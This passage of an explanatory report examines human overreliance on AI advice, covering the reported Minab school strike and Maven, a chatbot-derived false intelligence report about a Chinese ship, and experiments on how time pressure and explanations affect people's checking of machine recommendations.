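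A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because staff had prepared lists before the war and many people could work on them at once. Preparing such a list, including judging whether each target served the aims of the operation, used to take hours. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, people familiar with a Pentagon review told Bloomberg that Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes.

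### The school at Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

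The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes commercial satellite images that showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, which these outlets relay, describes several missed chances to correct the record. CNN (2026) reported another missed chance in July, citing three people familiar with how commanders made the decisions. All the entries below rely on unnamed sources.

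| When | Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An analyst noticed that the site had changed | The analyst's note went into a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| Later years | Staff reviewed the building again | Nobody updated the main database |
| Before the strike | Databases warned that some target intelligence was badly out of date | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, according to CNN |
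| Before the strike | Specialists in civilian harm could have reviewed the site | None of them did, after cuts to their teams |
| Before the strike | Staff had Maven | Some expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence, and it did not |

Unnamed officials say overreliance on AI contributed to the attack on the school, because some Central Command staff trusted Maven to detect outdated records. The Pentagon has not published that finding, and no public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. As of October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, though the Pentagon officially said it was still under way.

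In an earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blames people rather than software, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. His account is compatible with Bloomberg's, since relying on software for a job it does not do is a human mistake. CNN's report is harder to reconcile with the idea that staff were waiting for a warning. If commanders bypassed a warning that the databases already gave, better software might only have given them another one to bypass. Different people may have made the two mistakes, and the unpublished report might show which mattered more.

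The reported reliance on Maven resembles the omission errors of Skitka's students, who missed events when their automated aid gave no alert. That aid did announce most events, so the lack of an alert was some evidence that nothing had happened. Suppose Central Command's staff believed that Maven would flag nine in ten outdated records and never flag a current one (invented figures). Whenever Maven raised no flag, they could have divided the odds that a record was outdated by ten. If Maven did not check for outdated records at all, the lack of a flag should not have changed the odds.

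Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for customers' data or any flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. After the attack, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The tools have already found some anomalies, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's report, as cited by Zee News. This suggests that software could have done some of the checking that staff assumed it was doing.

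People could also have compared the database entries with recent satellite images. At ten minutes per entry (again an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for about 20 people. Some images would be ambiguous, but a playground behind its own wall is a strong reason to look further. The order for an overwhelming air assault reportedly shortened the time for such work, but the school had been visible for years before that order. The mistake was an old entry in a database that people could read, so they could have found it without understanding a neural network.

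Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Faster software does not replace targeting specialists if their job was to notice what was missing from the records.

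### The report on the Chinese ship

During the same war, a report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the claim came from a chatbot's mistake and that US forces had nearly acted on it (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 18 September 2026). Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, so there is no official confirmation or denial. The many other reports of the episode repeat CNN's account without adding independent evidence.

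According to CNN's sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) quotes one source who called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started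 a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced the error.

The second use of AI may have mattered more than the first. A careful reader who saw a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen would ask where it came from. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Their trust is reasonable because the format normally means that a trained person has compared the sources and stands behind the conclusion. In this case, AI supplied the format without that work, and an officer reading the report could not see which parts came from the manifest, an intercept or the chatbot's own inference.

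This makes the commanders' error hard to call automation bias. An operator who gives too much weight to a machine's advice has to know, or at least suspect, that it comes from a machine, and the commanders apparently thought a colleague had written it. The term fits the analyst better. The analyst had the information about the manifest, and officials found the error when they later examined the underlying intelligence. So evidence against the chatbot's answer probably existed from the start, which is Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for calling a mistake automation bias.

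American standards for finished intelligence analysis already require analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The ship report would have been much less convincing if it had applied the same principle to AI with a line such as "a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest; no analyst has confirmed this". The label would have told commanders which claim to check before they sent aircraft. It would not have guaranteed that they checked it, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even when the word "Verify" appeared beside them.

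Checking also risked little because a cargo ship is slow, whereas boarding a Chinese one by mistake could have led to fighting with China. Under the earlier rule, so large a possible loss justifies a check even when the advice is very likely to be right. The officials who stopped the operation only had to compare the chatbot's conclusion with the intelligence, not work out how the chatbot had gone wrong, and they could have made that comparison before the aircraft took off.

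One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Some intelligence officials said AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce and share reports quickly. In *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian version of CNN's story, several sources complained that young analysts, who are used to these tools, are more likely to trust them without questioning them enough.

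### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion and could revise their first answer. The researchers attributed the suggestion to either a human analyst or an AI, and varied how competent the adviser sounded. They also asked participants how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it.

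People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how the adviser was described also affected the results.

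The researchers could randomize the advice but not people's knowledge of AI, so those who knew more may also have differed in education or confidence about the task. The participants came from the general public, and no one would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Serving officers have training and rules that might protect them, though similar advantages did not stop the airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's study from shutting down an engine that was not on fire.

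If the curve holds for soldiers, wide access to AI could be risky in its early stages, when many people have used a chatbot for a few months but few have learned how it fails. The Pentagon said more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar. The complaint about young analysts fits this concern, although people can use a tool often without understanding it.

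### How much approval can guarantee

US officials argue that AI lets commanders decide faster and that the country must not fall behind China. In January 2026 Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. One of its projects provides decision support from campaign planning to strikes, and another aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a memo announcing the strategy called for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models.

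The argument for speed is strongest when a target can move or shoot back. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and the Patriot crews had about one minute to react to what looked like a missile. Planners can also argue that hitting many fixed sites on the first day stops an enemy from hiding equipment or firing back. That supports attacking quickly once the list is ready, but it does not explain why a particular building has to be on it. Omitting one doubtful site from a list of more than 1,000 would probably have made little difference to the assault on Iran. Software that reduces hours of work to minutes could give staff time to check more targets carefully, but whether they use it that way depends on how many targets their commanders ask for.

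The Israeli military and Central Command both point to human decisions as the safeguard. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum time for that judgement or list the evidence a commander must see. Its strictest reviews apply to weapons that can select targets themselves, so they would not have caught an old database entry that people approved for a Tomahawk strike. The Pentagon's AI principles also require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise appropriate judgement over their use. But according to Schuler, cited by CNN, military organisations use different systems and procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

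Critics think that human approval can become a formality, and the officers in +972's report described their own work in much the same way. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Indian Express reports that one of CNN's sources, who was familiar with current policy, said there was little clear guidance on preventing AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or friendly troops.

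The ship episode shows that a person can still stop an operation at a late stage. The officials had access to the underlying intelligence, took time to read it and could call off the boarding. An officer who has 20 seconds to look at only a name and a score may have the same formal authority but much less chance of finding an error.

Armed forces could test how well officers check targets by planting known errors in the target lists for an exercise, such as a school still recorded as a barracks, and counting how many the officers catch at different speeds. Approval rates are weaker evidence, because a high rate may mean only that most of the proposed targets are sound. Festor and colleagues tested intensive-care doctors in much the same way, using deliberately unsafe doses. Publishing the results of such exercises would give Congress better evidence than an assurance that a person approved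 every strike.

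## Timed experiments with puzzles, chatbots and simulated emergencies

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target is in a hurry, but he may also have too much work, poor information and a commander who wants more targets, so we can't tell from his mistakes how much the deadline contributed. Experimenters can give people the same task and advice and vary only the time limit. Their results conflict on whether a deadline makes people rely more on a machine, but there is somewhat better evidence that hurried people are worse at correcting the machine when it is wrong.

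### Medicines for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to act as doctors to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. One alien had a migraine, thirst, bloating, vomiting and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. Vitamins would also have worked, but they were second best because they accounted for fewer of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

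An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a reason, such as "low blood pressure", that participants could check against the rules on the screen, so opacity explains little of the results that follow.

One group saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. A second had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This is a simple form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. A third group got a random mixture of early advice, late advice and no advice, and a fourth had no AI. The timer suggested 60 seconds for each alien and turned red after that, but participants could carry on.

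In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timer on in every other shift. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted. With early advice, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timer kept up their speed after it disappeared, so the untimed shifts were not a reliable baseline. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer on throughout or without it.

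| Second experiment | Accuracy, no timer / timer | Seconds per alien, no timer / timer | Overreliance, no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice before a first answer | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

The timer clearly increased overreliance when the advice came first. The increase was marginal when the advice came late, and in the mixed group overreliance was slightly lower with the timer. Accuracy barely fell in any group with an AI because the recommendations were usually good, but people working alone did much worse under the timer.

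Participants may have been reasonable to trade some accuracy for speed. At the average speeds in the table, a person with the timer would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with early advice and 22 with late advice, scoring roughly 22 and 17 points. With early advice, she would also accept about seven imperfect recommendations instead of four. Early advice looks better if the remaining patients are getting worse while they wait, but it may not be if a wrong medicine kills. The scores don't reflect that harm, because a wrong prescription scored no lower than an untreated alien.

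Some people were consistently more prone to overreliance than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied in the first ten minutes, and a person's group predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the timer. The test results suggest that roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with half by chance. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly. The researchers also report that quicker participants overrelied more, but the correlation they give, −0.04 among about 136 people, is far too small to produce the reported p-value of 0.0008 and may be some other statistic.

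In the first experiment, people's behaviour in an opening shift predicted their later overreliance when the shift was timed, but not when it was untimed. The groups were small (59 and 41 people). If the difference is real, employers may not be able to tell who will overrely on a system in a rush by watching staff use it without time pressure.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people prone to overreliance might benefit from answering before they see the advice. On hard puzzles with the timer, they scored about 55% with early advice and 70% with late advice. The others did about as well either way and were faster with early advice.

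### A chatbot and a 30-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to consult a chatbot, whereas the advice in the alien experiment appeared automatically. Across three studies, 1,372 people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

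The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, along with a short justification. Participants could often have checked an answer in seconds. For example, if the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle.

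The first study had no time limit. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who could use it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed about four in five of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also 11.7 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

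In the second study, 228 people had 30 seconds per question and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one question.

| Second study | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Questions on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed, once opened | 80.3% | 67.4% |
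| Wrong advice followed, once opened | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The 30-second limit did not make people open the chatbot more often, or follow its advice more often once they had opened it, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to increase reliance. The limit made people's answers worse whether or not the chatbot was available. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, and anyone who used the chatbot had to type a question and read the reply within the limit. Some people may have followed its correct advice less often because they ran out of time.

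Shaw and Nave also conclude that an accurate chatbot reduced the effect of the time limit. When the chatbot was accurate, people who opened it at least twice got 80.0% of the questions right without the limit and 71.3% with it, a smaller drop than among people who rarely used the chatbot. But participants chose how often to use it, and the frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so the two groups differed in more than chatbot use. An accurate chatbot raised scores, but when Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, the limit lowered scores by 13.5 percentage points both on questions without the chatbot and on questions where it was accurate.

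The pooled data do show that the limit made people worse at correcting the chatbot. Shaw and Nave looked at questions on which a participant had opened the chatbot and its answer was wrong. Under the limit, people rejected that answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points fewer than otherwise. In another 13.8%, about 8 points more than otherwise, they rejected it and still got the question wrong. So most of the lost corrections became failed attempts, and only about 4 points' worth became extra obedience. (These figures imply that people followed 80% of wrong answers under the limit, rather than the 72.3% in the table; perhaps the two analyses treated unanswered questions differently.)

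In the paper's statistical model, the odds of surrender were 3.19 times as high under the time limit, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 9.88. The model compares following a wrong answer with successfully correcting it, so the odds rise when corrections fail, even if people follow wrong answers hardly more often. The increase therefore need not contradict the second study.

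### Studies that disagree

*Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a conference paper from the psychologist Stephen Rice's group, found that people depended more on an automated aid when they were rushed. Greater dependence can improve performance if the aid is better than the person, because deferring to it prevents some of the mistakes a hurried person would make.

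Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such gain. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each luggage X-ray for dangerous items. In one experiment, the aid's advice came before they inspected the image, and the shorter limit made them less accurate with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working without an aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

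These results are better evidence about accuracy than about reliance, though they are sometimes contrasted with Rice's as evidence that people rely less on automation under pressure. Time pressure lowered performance when the advice came first, which suggests that people did not simply defer to the highly reliable aid. But they may have followed it somewhat more often under pressure and still done worse by making more mistakes when they overruled it.

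Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) report results that support Rice's position in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the system's decision improved accuracy most when the faces had been shown for only 2 seconds.

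Hurried people can improve more with the system's help without relying on it more, because they start with more mistakes to correct. As an invented example, suppose the system is always right and people switch to its answer in 60% of disagreements, however long they have seen the faces. Someone who starts with 75% of answers right gains 15 percentage points, and someone who starts with 65% gains 21. Responses to wrong advice would be a better test of reliance, but each participant saw only two wrong decisions from the system at each viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, produced the expected pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

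Shiye Cao and colleagues (2023) shortened either the time people had to give a first answer or the time they had to revise it after seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. The effects also varied with the type of task.

### The time it takes to use advice

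Cao's result may explain why some of these findings differ. A deadline may increase reliance on advice when accepting it is quicker than working out an answer, and reduce reliance when people don't have time to read the advice. Copying the machine is a quick way to finish for someone without an answer, but a person who already has one can finish at once by keeping it.

The alien experiment broadly fits this explanation. With the timer, overreliance rose by 18 points when advice came early and let participants skip a long puzzle, and by 8 points when it came late. Under the explanation, however, overreliance on late advice should have fallen, or at least not risen. Perhaps one line of text was too quick to read to put anyone off. The 30-second limit did not increase the number of people who used Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which took time to consult. Pathologists, who saw the network's estimate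 beside the tissue, relied on it slightly more with a ten-second countdown.

Rieger and Manzey's luggage results don't fit well with the idea that people under time pressure defer to a machine to save time. Following advice that arrived before the inspection should have saved hurried screeners the most time, yet that advice did not protect their performance from the shorter time limit. Saving time also cannot fully explain Hua's result, because her participants had already answered when the advice came. Seeing the faces for only two seconds probably left them less sure of their answers, which gave them another reason to defer. But if less time always had this effect, Cao's participants should have relied more on the advice whenever they had less time before their first answer, and they did not.

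The results of another experiment don't fit the idea that a deadline simply makes people rely more, or less, on the machine. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's opinion and could then change their answer. In one condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if given within 30 seconds.

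For some participants, the AI's opinion came with a written justification from ChatGPT. Under the time limit, these participants were worse at telling good advice from bad. They were less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice and less likely to keep a right answer after bad advice. In a statistical model that combined all the conditions, only the second effect remained clear. Participants under the limit used less time than it allowed, taking about 20 seconds per review compared with 30 in the other conditions.

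Haduong and Smith's participants also had little to check the advice against, because people working alone get only about 55% right on this task, barely better than guessing. Half of the AI's opinions in the experiment were wrong, and people with such weak judgement on the task would struggle to identify them even without time pressure.

A direct test of the explanation would vary the time needed to read the advice independently of the time needed to solve the task. It would also help to know what people looked at before accepting the advice. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had participants uncover each X-ray with a mouse and recorded how much of it they had seen when they decided. Researchers could use such a record to distinguish people who accepted the advice without looking from those who looked and were persuaded.

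### A robot in the smoke

In all of these experiments, a mistake cost participants at most a small payment. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tried to make the danger feel real in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them it took a sensible route, and for the other half it first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the participant was inside the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the door they had come in by was available and marked with an exit sign.

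All 26 participants followed the robot, including the about 13 who had just watched it lose its way. Because that second group was so small, its result is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, which would still be high for a robot that had failed minutes earlier.

Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because the back exit was real. The robot was also labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", and a person might reasonably assume that a building's emergency robot could point out an exit that visitors didn't know about. In a small follow-up with six participants, the robot's directions were worse: it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out and furniture partly blocking the entrance. Two participants went in, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

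Participants could have checked the robot's advice in a few seconds by remembering the way they came in and looking for the exit sign, without knowing how the robot chose its directions. The researchers compared a good guide with a bad one, but not an emergency with an ordinary walk out of the building, so the experiment can't show how much of the obedience came from the alarm, which may have made no difference.

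### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to imagine commanding armed drones. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

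The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement in about 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and about 67% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones. Making the robot more humanlike increased trust modestly at most.

Whether it was sensible for participants to give way depends on how accurate they thought the robot was. A person who is right 70% of the time should change her answer after a disagreement only if she thinks the other party, judging independently, is right more than 70% of the time. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong, but not that it was guessing, and gave them no feedback that would have revealed this. The mark on the picture had also disappeared, so participants could check the robot's answer only against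 their own memory. If the display had let them look at the marked picture again, they would have had almost no need for the robot's opinion.

Holbrook and colleagues did not compare hurried with unhurried decisions either. They made the judgement uncertain by showing the pictures briefly, which is a different problem from having too little time to question advice. Extra time to decide would not have helped their participants see what was wrong with a target, whereas an officer with a clear satellite image could see it in 20 seconds.

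### From volunteers to professionals

Nearly all participants in these experiments were new to the task, which matters if reliance on the machine depends on how long it takes to work out an answer. The intensive-care doctors who rejected extreme doses already had a dose in mind, so copying the machine would have saved them little effort. In the alien puzzles, the rules are different every time, so nobody can practise enough to see the answer at a glance. Swaroop and colleagues point out that such puzzles may keep everyone thinking slowly, which would hide some of the benefit of making people answer first.

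Hua and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which even professional facial examiners, like novices, matched faces less accurately when they saw them for 2 seconds instead of 30. They also report target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. Officers there usually have longer than the ten-second maximum in Hua and colleagues' own experiment, but they have other tasks to do in that time. Impostors will also be much rarer than mismatched pairs were in the experiment, where they made up half of the test.

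Professionals also have stronger reasons to get the answer right. In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A doctor or an officer has far more at stake but often learns of a mistake much later, if at all, so the improvement may not carry over to their work.

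The effects are unlikely to be the same size in real workplaces, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions and Holbrook's robot was guessing, and few organisations would keep a system that bad. These experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so they can show that a time limit or a piece of wrong advice changed the behaviour of the people tested. That makes it reasonable to look for the same change in a hospital or a command post, but only a test on the people who work there can show how large it is.

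Even a timed experiment with professionals could underestimate the effect of time pressure. After one five-minute shift with a timer, Swaroop's participants kept working quickly without it. Pathologists and dispatchers have worked under pressure for years, and may take the same shortcuts in the untimed half of an experiment.

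## Explanations and enforced pauses as ways to make people check

Designers who want people to check a machine's advice have mostly tried explaining the advice, which should make it easier to check, or adding a step that makes people think before they accept it. Trials with health professionals have found little benefit from explanations. The added step has reduced overreliance in some experiments, but it takes time and people dislike it.

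### Heat maps from a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large trial of AI explanations. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. For six of the patients they also saw an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw the AI's heat maps of the X-rays.

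Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In the trial, heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to biased predictions, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have slightly worsened the loss or reversed more than half of it. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises this result as showing that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a firmer conclusion than the trial supports.

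The maps should have had a good chance of helping, because they revealed the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw bones highlighted in a supposed case of pneumonia had a reason to discard the prediction, and could also check it against the symptoms, the examination and the X-ray. Many clinicians apparently did not look at the maps, or did not recognize the highlighted bones as a reason to doubt the prediction.

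In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers, 54 of them students, whether X-rays of an arm or hand showed a problem such as a fracture. Each judged up to three examinations, answering first unaided, then after seeing a heat map, and finally after seeing the AI's verdict and its confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

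When something was wrong with the patient, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.5% after the heat map. (The paper's text gives a larger fall, from 65.85% to 57.62%.) Students did worst, falling from 63.3% to 50.7%. When the AI was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% after the heat map, then rose to 62.6% after the plain verdict. This comparison overstates the verdict's benefit, because participants had judged one image at a time until then but saw all the images from an examination again before the verdict, and a fracture may be visible from only one angle. The study also had no group that took a second look without a heat map, and over 40% of participants used a phone, on which hairline fractures are hard to see.

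### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might even make wrong advice more convincing. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone got advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right half the time. About half also saw how the car's features had affected the prediction. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one once, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

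People who found the AI transparent also tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage overreliance in this way. But they randomized only the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI, and the correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. Participants rated the AI only after finishing the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it more generously. People who found the AI transparent also switched more towards its right answers, by about the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that people who feel they understand an AI follow it more, but not that explanations caused the harmful switches.

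There is firmer evidence that written reasons from a language model change how much people rely on it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw reasons written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. Extremely persuasive reasons had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

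Although the model was right about 70% of the time, relying on it more did not raise accuracy. An analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance came when the prediction was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. In the earlier dosing experiment, by contrast, intensive-care doctors prescribed much the same with or without a list of reasons.

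### A path through a maze

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues responded to these poor results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. An explanation will therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the task, which many explanations in earlier experiments did not do.

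Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Suppose the AI says that the right exit is B. To check this alone, a person has to trace a route from the start and back out of dead ends, which could take minutes in a large maze. If the AI also marks its path, she only has to follow the line. The answer is right if the line reaches B without crossing a wall, and she has a reason to reject it if the line does cross one. She can check this without knowing how the AI found the path.

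Suppose a network reports a fracture and a heat map highlights part of the wrist. The radiographer knows where to look, but she still has to decide whether the faint line there is a fracture, which is the judgement she was originally asked to make. If the network reports *no* fracture, the map helps even less, because she can confirm that only by searching the whole image.

Marked paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where they saved the most effort, but not in easy ones. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and people overrelied less when a right answer earned more money. These results support the argument about effort, though mazes are an unusually favorable test of it.

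Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that an explanation is useonly to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that merely describing the AI's reasoning does not do this. It adds that most tasks allow no easy verification, whatever the explanation. Some parts of a task may still be easy to verify. For example, if a program warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin and links to the entry in her record, a doctor can read the entry in seconds.

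People do not always check an answer when they can. Participants in the alien-medicine experiment could compare the AI's reason with rules on the same screen, yet they accepted 41% of its imperfect recommendations when the advice came early and there was no timer.

### Making people ask, answer or wait

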